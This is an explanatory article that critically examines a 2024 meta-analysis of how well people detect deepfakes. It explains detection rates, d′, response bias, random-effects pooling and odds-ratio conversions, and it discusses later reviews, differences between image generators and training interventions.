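# Can people detect deepfakes? The 2024 meta-analysis by Diel and colleagues

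## How the detection of deepfakes is scored

People trying to identify AI-generated images, video, audio and text do about as well, on average, as they would by guessing. In *Human performance in detecting deepfakes*, Diel, Lalgi and colleagues (2024) pooled the results of 56 papers with 86,155 participants and found a detection rate of 55.54%, which was not significantly above 50%.

A detection rate is the share of fake items that viewers call fake. It doesn't reflect how the same viewers judge genuine items, so a rate near 50% can come from people who cannot tell fake from genuine at all, or from people who tell them apart moderately well but are reluctant to call anything fake. Separating these cases requires other measures, and interpreting the pooled figure requires some understanding of how a meta-analysis (a statistical combination of many studies) turns dozens of scores into one.

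### What counts as a deepfake

The word "deepfake" joins "deep learning", the technique behind most current AI, to "fake". It dates from 2017, when a Reddit user named u/deepfakes posted home-made videos. Researchers still disagree about what it covers. Diel and colleagues define deepfakes as AI-generated media designed to look real, often with the intent to deceive, and they count text along with images, audio and video. Somoray, Miller and Holmes (2025), in *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection*, included only material that imitates an existing person. That covers videos and images in which software has swapped a face, blended two faces or matched the lips to new words, as well as recordings that copy a particular voice. They left out retouched pictures and faces invented by software, because imitations of real people have more potential for harm. Stockner, Convertino and colleagues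 (2026), in *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?*, covered only faces.

What counts as a deepfake determines which studies enter an average. Somoray and colleagues excluded 62 records in their main round of full-text screening, 15 of them because the test items were synthetic but did not imitate a real person. The tasks also differ for the viewer. Viewers can detect a forged speech by a president because the words sound out of character, but they have no original to compare with a portrait of a person who does not exist, and no face or voice to inspect in an essay from a language model.

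### What happens in a test

In the most common design, participants judge one item at a time as real or fake. Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) ran a fairly typical version in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*. Their 172 participants, aged 18 to 30, first studied a few labeled real and synthetic faces and did three practice trials with feedback. They then saw 40 faces in random order, 20 of them photographs of real people and 20 made with the image generator Adobe Firefly. Each face appeared for 2.75 seconds, after which participants chose between "of a real person" and "artificially synthesized" and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They received no feedback during this task. A parallel task used 40 voices, half of them clones, and each clip played only once.

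Each answer in such a test has one of four outcomes. Calling a fake item fake is a hit, and calling it real is a miss. Calling a genuine item fake is a false alarm, and calling it real is a correct rejection. *Finding counterfeited banknotes*, a 2020 study of how people spot forged money, sorts answers the same way. Both errors have clear consequences with money. Central banks do not reimburse counterfeits, so a miss costs the holder the value of the note. False alarms matter too, because cash would stop working as a means of payment if people kept refusing genuine notes.

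"Hit" and "false alarm" can mean different things in different papers. Ivory and colleagues treat "real" as the thing to detect, so they count a real face that the participant called real as a "hit" and a synthetic face that the participant called real as a "false alarm".

Other tests add "I do not know" as an answer or ask viewers to rate authenticity on a scale. Groh and colleagues, whose work Somoray and colleagues review, scored each correct answer by the viewer's confidence, so a correct answer given with 82% confidence earned 0.82. Wöhler and colleagues did not mention fakes. They asked "did you notice anything in the video?" and recorded a detection only when the participant volunteered a suspicion. Across studies with such indirect questions, Somoray and colleagues found detection rates from 0% to 83.5%. Where researchers asked directly, average accuracy ranged from 57.6% to 75.43%.

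### Two viewers with the same detection rate

Two proportions fully summarize a viewer's results on a real-or-fake test. The detection rate is hits divided by the number of fakes, and the false alarm rate is false alarms divided by the number of genuine items. Overall accuracy, the share of all items that the viewer judges correctly, can be calculated from these two rates. According to a University of Birmingham handout, it equals 0.5 + (detection rate − false alarm rate) / 2 when the test has equal numbers of fake and genuine items.

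Suppose two viewers each judge 100 fakes and 100 genuine items. Viewer A labels 50 of the fakes and 25 of the genuine items as fake. Viewer B labels 50 of the fakes and 50 of the genuine items as fake. Both have a detection rate of 50%, but A is right about 125 of the 200 items, an overall accuracy of 62.5%, while B is right about 100, or 50%. An item that A labels as fake is fake two times in three, compared with one in two for B. The detection rate alone would make both viewers appear to perform at chance.

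Overall accuracy separates these two viewers, but it changes with the share of items that are fake. If only 20 of the 200 items were fake, Viewer A would score 72.5% with no change in ability, and a person who answered "real" every time would score 90%. *Deceptively simple*, a 2013 paper on lie detection, makes this objection to percent-correct scores, because a tendency to believe people raises the score when true messages outnumber lies and can be mistaken for skill.

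### Separating ability from habit

That habit is a response bias, a tendency to give one answer regardless of the item. A bias towards answering "real" is called truth bias. Psychologists use signal detection theory to measure response bias separately from the ability to tell real items from fake ones. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) describe the method in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*.

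The theory supposes that each item leaves the viewer with an impression of how fake it seems. Fakes seem faker on average, but the impressions vary, and the range for fakes overlaps the range for genuine items. The viewer sets a threshold, called the criterion, and answers "fake" whenever the impression exceeds it. A viewer who lowers the criterion catches more fakes but also calls more genuine items fake, which are false alarms. A viewer can catch more fakes with fewer false alarms only if the two ranges overlap less. Stanislaw and Todorov give the example of factory inspectors, who often catch fewer faulty items as a shift wears on. This usually happens because their criterion changes, and factories have adopted remedies that would fail if the inspectors had instead become worse at telling faulty items from good ones.

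The measure of ability is d′ (d-prime), the distance between the average impression of fakes and the average impression of genuine items, in standard deviations:

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 25% becomes −0.67 and 75% becomes +0.67. Viewer A's d′ is 0 − (−0.67), or about 0.67. Viewer B's d′ is 0 − 0 = 0, the value for someone who cannot tell fake from genuine.

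A companion measure, c, captures response bias. It is the average of the same two z values with the sign reversed. Viewer A has a c of about 0.34. When fakes are the target, a positive value means a tendency to answer "real". If A lost that tendency and kept the same d′, A would catch 63% of the fakes and wrongly call 37% of the genuine items fake. The detection rate would rise by 13 points with no gain in ability, and overall accuracy would barely change.

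When viewers give ratings instead of yes-or-no answers, researchers often report the AUC (area under the curve). They treat each point on the rating scale as a possible criterion for calling an item fake, plot the detection rate against the false alarm rate at each one, and measure the area under the curve. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen fake gets a higher fakeness rating than a randomly chosen genuine item, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

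| Measure | Viewer A | Viewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 50% | 50% |
| False alarm rate | 25% | 50% |
| Overall accuracy (equal numbers of fake and genuine) | 62.5% | 50% |
| d′ | 0.67 | 0 |
| c (positive = leans towards "real") | 0.34 | 0 |
| AUC, estimated from d′ | 0.68 | 0.5 |

The AUC is also the expected score when a viewer sees a fake and a genuine item together and has to pick the fake. This task is easier than judging items one at a time. In one study of blended faces that Somoray and colleagues tabulate, participants scored 75.43% when they chose between images and 69.92% when they saw the images one after another. Under the theory, an unbiased viewer who scores 69.92% on single items should score about 77% on pairs, so the gap can be explained without any difference in ability.

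Viewer A has a close counterpart in real data. In *Is this real?*, by Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), 1,901 undergraduates rated 70 ten-second videos, half of them fake. They judged 50% of the fake videos and 25% of the real ones to be fake, for an overall accuracy of 63% and an AUC of 0.67. The 2,203 undergraduates who rated still faces did much worse, judging 31% of the fakes and 33% of the real faces to be fake, with an AUC of 0.53. They caught few fakes because they could barely tell the two kinds of face apart and mostly answered "real". FaceForensics, a detection program that the researchers ran on the same videos, had the opposite bias. It labelled 83% of the fake videos and 86% of the real ones as fake, so its high detection rate does not show that it could tell them apart.

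People can also have a real but very small ability to detect deepfakes. The results of Ivory and colleagues work out to a detection rate of about 51% for cloned voices and a false alarm rate of about 44%. The d′ was 0.20, and overall accuracy was 53.95%, which was significantly above chance but of little practical use.

All of these measures rest on assumptions. d′ is independent of bias only if the impressions of fake and genuine items both follow a bell curve with the same spread, and researchers cannot check this from yes-or-no answers. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues had ratings instead, found that the ratings met neither condition, and so used the AUC. In a short test, a viewer may also catch every fake, which makes z infinite. Researchers commonly handle a score of 20 out of 20 by entering 19.5 instead.

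Diel and colleagues use "sensitivity" in two senses in their abstract. In signal detection theory, it means the ability that d′ measures, while in medicine and machine learning it means the detection rate.

### How a meta-analysis pools studies

A meta-analysis starts by expressing each study's result in a common measure, such as percent correct or d′. Each result is called an effect, and k is the number of effects. One paper can supply several effects, and Diel and colleagues drew 137 from 56 papers. To calculate the pooled estimate, which is a weighted average, the analyst multiplies each effect by its weight, adds up the products and divides by the sum of the weights. A very common weight is 1 divided by the variance of the effect, as Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026) explain in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, a chapter of the reviewers' handbook published by the medical-evidence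 organisation Cochrane. Large studies have small variances, so they get more weight.

The simplest form of this method, the fixed-effect model, usually rests on the assumption that every study estimates the same true value and that the results differ only through sampling error. That is implausible for deepfakes, given how much the items and tests vary. Variation beyond what sampling error would produce is called heterogeneity. A random-effects model allows for it by treating the true values as scattered around an average. The analyst estimates the variance of that scatter, τ² (tau squared), and adds it to each study's variance, so the weight becomes 1 / (variance + τ²). This makes the weights more equal. In a worked example on hospital rehabilitation from Cochrane training slides, the most precise of five trials has more than four times the weight of the least precise under a fixed-effect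 model and about three times the weight under a random-effects model.

The analyst puts a 95% confidence interval around the pooled average to show how uncertain it is. If the interval includes 50%, the average is not significantly different from 50%. Under random effects, the interval's width depends heavily on τ², which extra participants do not reduce. Suppose that 25 studies each have a standard error of 3 percentage points, and that their true scores have a standard deviation (τ) of 15 points. The interval then extends 6.0 points to either side of the average. With a hundred times as many participants in every study, the standard errors fall to 0.3 points, but the interval still extends 5.9 points to either side. If all the studies shared one true score, the same increase in participants would cut that distance from 1.2 points to 0.1. Adding studies does narrow the interval. In the first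 example, having 100 studies of the original size instead of 25 would reduce the distance from 6.0 points to 3.0.

Diel and colleagues report an interval of 48.87% to 62.10%. With so many participants, sampling error alone could not make it that wide, so most of the width must come from differences between the studies.

Even a wide confidence interval understates the differences between studies. Deeks and colleagues warn that it describes uncertainty about the average, though readers often take it for the spread of the studies. For the spread, they recommend a prediction interval, the range in which the true score of a new, similar study would probably fall. With the 25 invented studies and an average of 55%, the confidence interval runs from 49% to 61%, and the prediction interval from about 23% to 87%. Somoray and colleagues judged that their 40 studies varied too much in design and measures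 to be averaged, so they summarised them in words.

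## What the review pooled and what "chance" means in its result

Alexander Diel, a postdoctoral researcher in psychology, published the review in *Computers in Human Behavior Reports* in December 2024 with Tania Lalgi, Isabel Carolin Schröter, Karl F. MacDorman, Martin Teufel and Alexander Bäuerle. In June and October 2024 they searched PubMed, ScienceGov, JSTOR and Google Scholar, and the references in papers they had found, for studies that measured how well people detect deepfakes. They included only studies that presented new empirical work and used high-quality deepfakes.

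The review required deepfakes to be "high-quality", so its average describes convincing fakes, not everything that circulates online. The abstract doesn't define the term, but some researchers screen their own deepfakes for quality. For their later study of faces, Pehlivanoglu and colleagues generated a large set of images, discarded those with warping or similar flaws, and kept 300. Because of the search dates, the review also covers only deepfakes from October 2024 or earlier.

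Diel and colleagues pooled their 137 effects using three measures: percentages, odds ratios and d′. Sixty-seven effects were percentages and 62 were odds ratios, which leaves eight for d′ if no effect counted towards two measures.

| Medium | Detection rate | 95% confidence interval | k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | 62.08% | 38.23% to 83.18% | 8 |
| Images | 53.16% | 42.12% to 64.64% | 18 |
| Text | 52.00% | 37.42% to 65.88% | 15 |
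| Video | 57.31% | 47.80% to 66.57% | 26 |
| All media | 55.54% | 48.87% to 62.10% | 67 |

All five intervals include 50%. For d′, the abstract has only a statement that the values did not differ significantly from chance.

### An interval that includes 50%

In the published abstract, Diel and colleagues write that detection rates were "not significantly above chance because 95% confidence intervals crossed 50%". The preprint had a stronger title, *As good as chance*, and its abstract described performance as "consistently at chance level" in all four media. The percentages and intervals are identical in the two versions, and only the published wording follows from them.

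A non-significant result does not establish that the true value is 50%. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) lists this inference among 25 common misreadings of statistics. Data compatible with 50% are also compatible with many other values, and the best-fitting value is the estimate itself, 55.54%.

The published interval is enough to work out how well other values fit the data. Higgins, Li and Deeks (2024) explain in *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect*, another chapter of the Cochrane handbook, that dividing the width of a 95% interval by 3.92 gives the standard error. The width is 13.23 points, so the standard error is about 3.4 points. The estimate is therefore 1.64 standard errors above 50%, which gives a P value of about 0.10. If the true average were 50% and the statistical model were right, about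 one meta-analysis in ten would produce an average at least this far from 50% in either direction. A true average of 61% is as far from the estimate as 50% is, so it fits the data equally well.

The audio average, 62%, is the highest of the four, but it does not differ significantly from 50% because it comes from only eight effects, which vary too much to give a precise estimate. By the same calculation, a true average of 74% would fit the audio data as well as 50%. The result therefore does not show that people detect audio deepfakes only at chance level.

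To show that performance is at chance, researchers must decide beforehand what difference from 50% is too small to matter, and then show that the whole interval falls within that margin. If the margin were 5 points either way, the interval would have to lie between 45% and 55%. The interval for all media combined extends to 62.10%, and even the estimate falls just outside the margin. None of the intervals for individual media types would fit within it either.

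*Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of 55 studies of how people interpret such results, found that misunderstandings of this kind are widespread even among people with advanced training.

### Fifty percent as the benchmark

For a detection rate, 50% is the right benchmark only if a person who is guessing answers "fake" half the time. Someone who ignores the items and answers "fake" 30% of the time will catch about 30% of the fakes and wrongly flag about 30% of the genuine items. This person's detection rate is 20 points below 50%, but it is what guessing would produce. Viewers therefore show an ability to detect deepfakes only if their detection rate is higher than their false alarm rate, the share of genuine items they call fake.

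As with Viewers A and B, the pooled figure can be read in more than one way. The table below keeps the share of fakes caught at 55.54% and varies how often viewers call genuine items fake.

| False alarm rate | Overall accuracy, equal numbers of each | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 65% | 0.81 |
| 40% | 58% | 0.39 |
| 55.54% | 50% | 0 |
| 70% | 43% | −0.39 |

A detection rate of 55.54% could therefore reflect moderate ability, no ability, or a tendency to get the answer backwards. The face results of Pehlivanoglu and colleagues look much worse than guessing when compared with the 50% benchmark, but look like guessing when compared with the same participants' false alarm rate, which implies a d′ of about −0.06.

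Diel and colleagues also leave some doubt about which percentage they pooled. Their abstract uses both "detection rates (sensitivity)" and "detection accuracy" for the same figures. "Detection accuracy" could also mean overall accuracy, for which 50% is the right benchmark when a test has equal numbers of fake and genuine items. If the 67 effects include both sensitivity and overall accuracy, the average combines measures for which 50% means different things.

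The d′ result avoids this difficulty, because guessing gives a d′ of 0 whatever the response bias. The d′ result in the abstract of Diel and colleagues therefore bears more directly on whether people can detect deepfakes than the 55.54% does. It is also the hardest result to evaluate, because it is reported without an average, an interval or a number of effects. If there were indeed only eight effects, a non-significant result would rule out little. For example, if d′ varied between studies with a standard deviation of 0.5, the confidence interval from eight studies would extend about 0.42 to either side of the average. An average d′ of 0.4, which corresponds to 58% correct answers for an unbiased viewer, would then still not differ significantly from chance.

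Pooled d′ values also depend on how each study corrects perfect scores. *The Connection Between Deception Detection and Financial Exploitation*, a study of lie detection with 12 videos, replaced rates of 100% and 0% with 99% and 1%, so a participant who made no mistakes would have a d′ of 4.65. Another correction counts 20 correct answers out of 20 as 19.5, which gives a perfect participant a d′ of 3.92 on a test with 20 fakes and 20 genuine items. The choice of correction matters little when most people have a d′ near zero, but it can influence an average based on a few short tests.

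### The spread behind the average

The word "consistently" in the preprint raises another issue, because the results that went into the average cannot have been consistent. The standard error of an average equals the spread of the individual results divided by the square root of their number, if the results are independent and have equal weight. Reversing that calculation gives a rough idea of the spread:

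3.4 × √67 ≈ 28 percentage points

This is the standard deviation of the 67 effects. For comparison, results spread evenly from 0% to 100% would have a standard deviation of 29 points.

The assumption of equal weight seems reasonable. If each medium's average is weighted by its number of effects, the combined average is 55.58%, close to the published 55.54%. A random-effects model also gives studies nearly equal weight when they differ this much. With a true spread of 28 points, a study with a standard error of 1 point gets only 3% more weight than one with a standard error of 5 points.

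The assumption that the effects are independent is more doubtful, because many papers supplied more than one effect, and effects from the same paper may share participants or test items. If the analysis allowed for this, and the 67 effects carried only as much information as 30 independent ones, the spread would be about 18 points. If the analysis ignored it, the published interval is probably too narrow, since Higgins and colleagues warn that counting the same participants twice makes a result look more precise than it is. The estimate of 28 points is very rough, but even a spread of 18 points would put many studies far from 50%.

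Differences between media explain little of this spread. The averages for the four media lie within 10 points of one another, but the same calculation within each medium gives a spread of about 24 points for images and for video, 28 for text and 32 for audio.

Sampling error explains little of the spread in scores either. Even if every study had a standard error of 10 points, which would be large for a test with more than a few dozen participants, the true scores would still have a standard deviation of about 26 points.

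Siemens, Borenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis*, suggest reporting both a prediction interval and the share of comparable studies that would fall above or below a meaningful threshold. In one of their examples, on exercise programmes for people with heart failure, the average benefit was clearly large enough to matter, but they expected only about 65% of comparable studies to reach that threshold.

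With a spread of 28 points, their method gives a true detection rate for deepfakes above 50% in about 58% of comparable studies, above 75% in about 24%, and below 25% in about 14%. These shares are only illustrative because the method relies on a bell curve, and with so wide a spread the prediction interval runs from about 0% to 111%, even though a detection rate cannot exceed 100%. Still, an average near 50% does not imply that viewers in a typical study scored near 50%.

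The choice of test items is one source of such differences. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues cite an experiment by Korshunov and Marcel, who sorted deepfake videos by difficulty. Participants detected 71% of the easy ones and 25% of the very difficult ones. A test with equal numbers of each would produce a detection rate of 48%, which looks like guessing even though people would do well on one half and badly on the other. Results also vary between people. In the video experiment by Pehlivanoglu and colleagues, individual participants' AUCs ranged from 0.35 to 0.98.

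### The odds ratio and the 39% figure

The 62 odds ratios seem to give a worse result. Diel and colleagues report a pooled odds ratio of 0.64, with an interval from 0.52 to 0.79, and convert it to a detection accuracy of 39%, which is below chance. This is hard to reconcile with the detection rate of 55.54%. The odds ratio's interval converts to 34% to 44%, which does not overlap with the interval for the detection rate.

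Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. A probability of 50% corresponds to odds of 1, and 75% to odds of 3. To turn odds back into a probability, one divides them by themselves plus 1:

0.64 / (1 + 0.64) = 0.39

Converting 0.64 to 39% is correct for odds, but 0.64 is an odds ratio, which is one set of odds divided by another. Higgins and colleagues explain that the number of events an odds ratio implies depends on how common the event is in the comparison group. The conversion to 39% works if the comparison is with even odds, as for a coin toss, because even odds equal 1 and dividing by 1 leaves the odds of catching a fake unchanged.

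Converting the ratio to a percentage does not work if the ratio compares correct answers on fakes with correct answers on genuine items. Viewer A's odds of being right are 1 for fakes and 3 for genuine items, so the ratio is 1/3. This converts to 25%, though A catches 50% of the fakes. The face results of Pehlivanoglu and colleagues give a ratio of 0.22, which converts to 18%, though the participants caught 31% of the fakes.

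A ratio of this kind measures response bias, not ability. For example, someone who catches 40% of fakes and is right about 60% of genuine items is guessing, while someone who catches 80% of fakes and is right about 90% of genuine items is very good at the task. Both have a ratio of 0.44, which converts to 31%.

A third possibility is that the ratio compares how often people answer "fake" to fakes and to genuine items. This version does measure ability. It is 3 for Viewer A and 1 for Viewer B, who cannot tell the two apart. A value of 0.64 would mean that people called genuine items fake more often than they called fakes fake. That can happen, and Pehlivanoglu and colleagues cite several studies in which generated faces looked more real to people than photographs did. It is harder to believe as an average across all media. With a detection rate of 55.54%, people would have to call 66% of genuine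 items fake, far more than in either experiment by Pehlivanoglu and colleagues.

The two results could be consistent if the odds ratio of 0.64 compares correct answers on fakes with correct answers on genuine items. A 55.54% detection rate corresponds to odds of 1.25. Dividing those odds by 0.64 gives odds of 1.95 for genuine items, or 66% correct. The next table repeats the calculation for each medium, using the percentages that Diel and colleagues derived from their odds ratios.

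| Medium | Detection rate | Percentage converted from the odds ratio | Accuracy on genuine items that would reconcile the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | 62.08% | 45% | 67% |
| Images | 53.16% | 35% | 68% |
| Text | 52.00% | 40% | 62% |
| Video | 57.31% | 40% | 67% |
| All media | 55.54% | 39% | 66% |

The values in the last column are plausible. If they were right, people would judge about 61% of items correctly in a test with equal numbers of fake and genuine items, and the low odds ratio would reflect truth bias. The review of faces by Stockner and colleagues found a similar pattern. Overall accuracy was 56.1%, significantly above chance, and people were more accurate on real faces than on fake ones. When researchers compare fakes with genuine items, this pattern tends to produce an odds ratio below 1, even though people perform better than chance overall.

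The 39% may still be correct. The odds ratios and the detection rates may come from different studies, and the studies that supplied the odds ratios may have used harder fakes. The comparison may also have been with even odds, in which case 39% is a correct conversion. The abstract doesn't state what the comparison was or explain the gap between 39% and 55.54%.

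## Differences between media, later reviews and attempts to help viewers

A later meta-analysis by Stockner and colleagues pooled 51 experiments from 36 studies, in which 13,197 people judged still images of faces. Overall accuracy was 56.1%, which was significantly above chance. Diel and colleagues had found a similar average, 55.54%, but it was not significantly above chance.

### Similar averages, opposite verdicts

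An average of 56.1% differs significantly from 50% if its standard error is below about 3.1 percentage points. In the review by Diel and colleagues, the standard error was about 3.4 points for all media together and 5.7 points for images, so a modest gain in precision is enough to make a non-significant result significant.

Some of that gain came from having 51 experiments on faces, compared with 18 effects for images in the earlier review. The face results probably also varied less, and the choice of measure is a likely reason. If they had varied as much as the earlier image results, with a standard deviation of about 24 points, the standard error for 51 experiments would still have been 3.4 points.

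Detection rates rise and fall with response bias, while overall accuracy hardly moves. Suppose that viewers in three studies have the same slight ability, a d′ of 0.3, and differ only in how readily they answer "fake":

| Response bias (c) | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (leans towards "real") | 36% | 26% | 55% |
| 0 | 56% | 44% | 56% |
| −0.5 (leans towards "fake") | 74% | 64% | 55% |

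The three detection rates average 55.5%, but they vary too much to rule out a true average of 50%. The overall accuracies differ by no more than one percentage point. If Diel and colleagues pooled mostly detection rates and Stockner and colleagues pooled overall accuracy, both conclusions could be correct for viewers who have a slight ability to detect deepfakes but differ widely in how readily they call something fake.

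An accuracy of 56.1% amounts to about six more correct answers per hundred than guessing, and Stockner and colleagues advise caution about its practical relevance. They also found high heterogeneity. Accuracy varied with publication year, study quality, deepfake type and how participants gave their answers.

### Reviews that did not calculate an average

Somoray and colleagues reviewed 40 studies and thought them too different from one another to pool. The studies had between 19 and 11,088 participants, and the tests ranged from a single fake clip to 100 pairs of fake and genuine clips. The studies also had no common measure of performance. Some reported the percentage of correct answers, some an AUC, some an average rating on a seven-point scale, and some the share of participants who noticed one particular fake. In tests with direct questions, average accuracy ranged from 57.6% to 75.43%,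 entirely above the 55.54% that Diel and colleagues found by pooling studies. However, Somoray and colleagues' search ended in December 2023, so their range describes older deepfakes.

A later review, *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026), covers 30 studies from 2025 and 2026, most of them on text. Ramos did not pool the results because the studies' designs, media, participants and outcomes differed so much. Most also reported only the share of correct answers across all judgments, without a score for each person. Accuracy ranged from 28%, for 20 language instructors judging translations, to 100%, for two expert poets judging a poem. The confidence interval was entirely above 50% for eight of 34 estimates and entirely below it for one.

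Ramos concludes that people do not identify AI-generated content reliably better than chance. But the count of eight studies above chance probably understates people's ability, because Ramos calculated each interval as if every rater had made only one judgment. By that method, a study with 21 raters and 71% accuracy would not count as above chance, and 12 of the 30 studies had 21 raters or fewer. In one of those 12, two raters identified AI-written personal statements with 97% and 99% accuracy, but Ramos does not count the study among those above 50%.

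### Faces, voices and videos

Audio has the highest average in the review by Diel and colleagues. It also ranks first in the count by Ramos, where all three estimates for voices are clearly above 50%, compared with three of seven for images and two of 24 for text. Neither ranking is secure, since different people judged different fakes in each medium. Nearly all the studies with 21 raters or fewer concerned text, so estimates for text had the least chance of being clearly above 50%.

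Ivory and colleagues found the opposite order among people they tested on both media, who classified 65.48% of the faces correctly (d′ = 0.85) but only 53.95% of the voices (d′ = 0.20). They were about equally confident in both tasks. For faces, their confidence was somewhat higher when they were right, but for voices it was unrelated to accuracy.

People who did well on faces did not reliably do well on voices. Scores on one task accounted for only 2% of the variation in scores on the other, and the link was not significant (p = 0.053). This is weak evidence that the skills are separate, because most of the differences between people on the voice task were probably luck, which would hide even a moderate link. Each person judged 20 real and 20 synthetic voices, so even if everyone were equally able, luck alone would give their d′ scores a standard deviation of about 0.4, close to the actual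 0.45.

Videos can be much easier to judge than either. Chen and Goh (2026), in *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together*, showed 195 people four short clips each, drawn from a pool of ten genuine and ten fake videos of public figures. Participants caught 72% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 21% of the genuine clips, for an overall accuracy of 76%. The task was probably easier because the speakers were well known. In about 80% of their judgments of fakes, participants said they had relied on what they saw, what they heard and what they already knew, and they would have no such background knowledge about a stranger.

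### The choice of generator

Ivory and colleagues compared faces from one image generator, Adobe Firefly, with voice clones from one service, ElevenLabs. Other generators could have reversed the result. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reported how much accuracy varies between generators within a single medium. The study tested 524 people, each on faces from one of five generators mixed with genuine photographs from Flickr.

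Three of the generators were generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network learns to produce faces that a second network cannot tell from photographs. Stable Diffusion 3.5 is a diffusion model, a newer type that turns random noise into an image step by step. The fifth was OpenAI's image generator, offered through GPT-5. The table gives viewers' average accuracy before they received any training.

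| Generator | Year | One image at a time | Real and fake side by side |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | 2020 | 57% | 62% |
| StyleGAN3 | 2021 | 65% | 67% |
| GRAM-HD | 2023 | 72% | 79% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 2024 | 89% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 78% | 85% |

The single-image scores differ by more than 30 points, about three times the gap between the highest and lowest averages for a type of media in the review by Diel and colleagues. Newer generators were not harder to detect. Guo and colleagues examined 100 images from each generator and found that more than half of those from Stable Diffusion 3.5 and GPT-5 looked too polished, a flaw that people can notice at a glance. A typical flaw of StyleGAN3 was a pattern of tiny ovals and diamonds in the skin, which is hard to see without magnification.

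These figures rank the generators only roughly, because everyone assigned to a generator judged the same ten single images before training, and another ten might have been easier or harder. The choice of images can matter even when the generator stays the same. *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray, Davis and colleagues, 2025) also used StyleGAN3 and took genuine faces from the same Flickr collection. When untrained people with ordinary face-recognition skills saw a real and a generated face side by side, they picked the generated one only 42% of the time, so they mistook it for the real one more often than not. The accuracy in the table is 67%.

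Image selection may explain part of this gap. Gray and colleagues left out faces with hats or glasses, and StyleGAN3 often renders accessories badly. Guo and colleagues found mismatched left and right sides in more than half of the glasses it generated. StyleGAN3 was also trained on that same Flickr collection, so its output resembles the genuine photographs in both experiments. The portraits from Stable Diffusion 3.5 and GPT-5 had a distinctive style, which may have made them easier to pick out.

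### Pooled results for viewers with help

Diel and colleagues also pooled 15 effects from tests in which viewers had help, and found a detection rate of 65.14% (interval 55.21% to 74.46%). They name three kinds of help. In feedback training, viewers judge a series of items and learn after each one whether they were right. With AI support, they see a detection program's assessment before they decide. Caricaturization exaggerates the distortions in a fake so that a slight warp in a face becomes obvious.

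The aided rate is significantly above 50% and the unaided rate is not, but that does not establish that the two rates differ. Their intervals overlap between 55.21% and 62.10%, but rates with overlapping intervals can still differ significantly, so the difference itself is a better test. It is 9.6 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −2 to +21 points if the two sets of results are independent. The pooled figures are therefore compatible with either a large benefit or none.

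The two averages also come from different groups of studies. Researchers testing a lesson on visible flaws have a reason to choose fakes with such flaws, which would be easier to detect even without the lesson. A randomized experiment avoids this problem because participants receive the aid or not at random, and everyone judges comparable items.

A higher detection rate may also reflect suspicion. With no change in d′, viewers who caught 55.54% of fakes would catch 65.14% if they lowered their criterion for answering "fake" by a quarter of a standard deviation. Stockner and colleagues found an accuracy of 62.2% in experiments that aimed to improve detection. Suspicion is a less likely explanation for that figure, because suspicious viewers also misjudge more real faces, but it too comes from comparing different experiments.

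### Better judgment or more suspicion

Simple attempts to help viewers have had little effect. In the studies that Somoray and colleagues reviewed, neither paying viewers for correct answers nor telling them about the dangers of deepfakes improved detection. Written tips, such as advice to look for unusually smooth skin, made no difference in two studies. Warning labels made viewers doubt genuine videos as well as fake ones, without helping them tell the two apart.

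Interactive training with example videos or feedback worked better, as did a media literacy course with lectures. Somoray and colleagues report these results as better detection performance, without separating fakes caught from genuine items wrongly flagged. People also scored higher when they saw an AI program's assessment. That score counted correct answers on both real and fake videos, so the increase suggests better discrimination. Ivory and colleagues warn, however, that people may rely too heavily on such programs. Diel and colleagues give no separate result for caricaturization in their abstract, so it is unclear from the abstract whether it improves discrimination.

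Training can both improve judgment and increase suspicion. Gray and colleagues pointed out flaws in six generated faces, such as a tooth in the middle of the mouth, and then gave ten practice trials with feedback. The training took about five minutes. Trained people with ordinary face-recognition skills caught 51% of the fakes, compared with 31% in an untrained group. More than half of that gain can be attributed to the loss of their bias towards answering "real". Their d′ improved from −0.49 to −0.07, but only to about chance. "Super-recognizers", people with exceptional face-recognition skills, went from chance to a d′ of 0.74.

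In a larger randomized experiment, Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of five short lessons:

- a written guide to common flaws
- the same guide with pictures
- a game of spotting errors
- practice with feedback but no tips
- an explanation of how image generators work

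The lessons raised accuracy on fake images by up to 13 points without reducing trust in real ones, so people became better at telling them apart.

Professionals can benefit from training too, though perhaps less than a recent experiment suggests. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated*, Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) gave 32 US intelligence analysts a 30-minute lesson. Each analyst judged one set of 40 images before the lesson and a different set of 40 afterwards, and the two groups of analysts saw the sets in opposite orders. The researchers report that the lesson raised accuracy by 9 percentage points, from 72%, which they attribute to a 14-point gain on real images.

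Their published regression results imply a smaller gain. The 9 points come from subtracting one group's change in accuracy from the other's. Both groups had the lesson, so the subtraction cancels out its average effect and leaves mostly the difference in difficulty between the two sets. When the same images are compared before and after the lesson, scores rise from 72% to 78% for set A and from 68% to 73% for set B. By this comparison, accuracy rose by about 8 points on AI-generated images and about 3 on real ones. The lesson still improved the analysts' ability to tell AI-generated images from real ones (d′ rose by 0.36, p = 0.003), and their small shift towards answering "AI-generated" was not significant.

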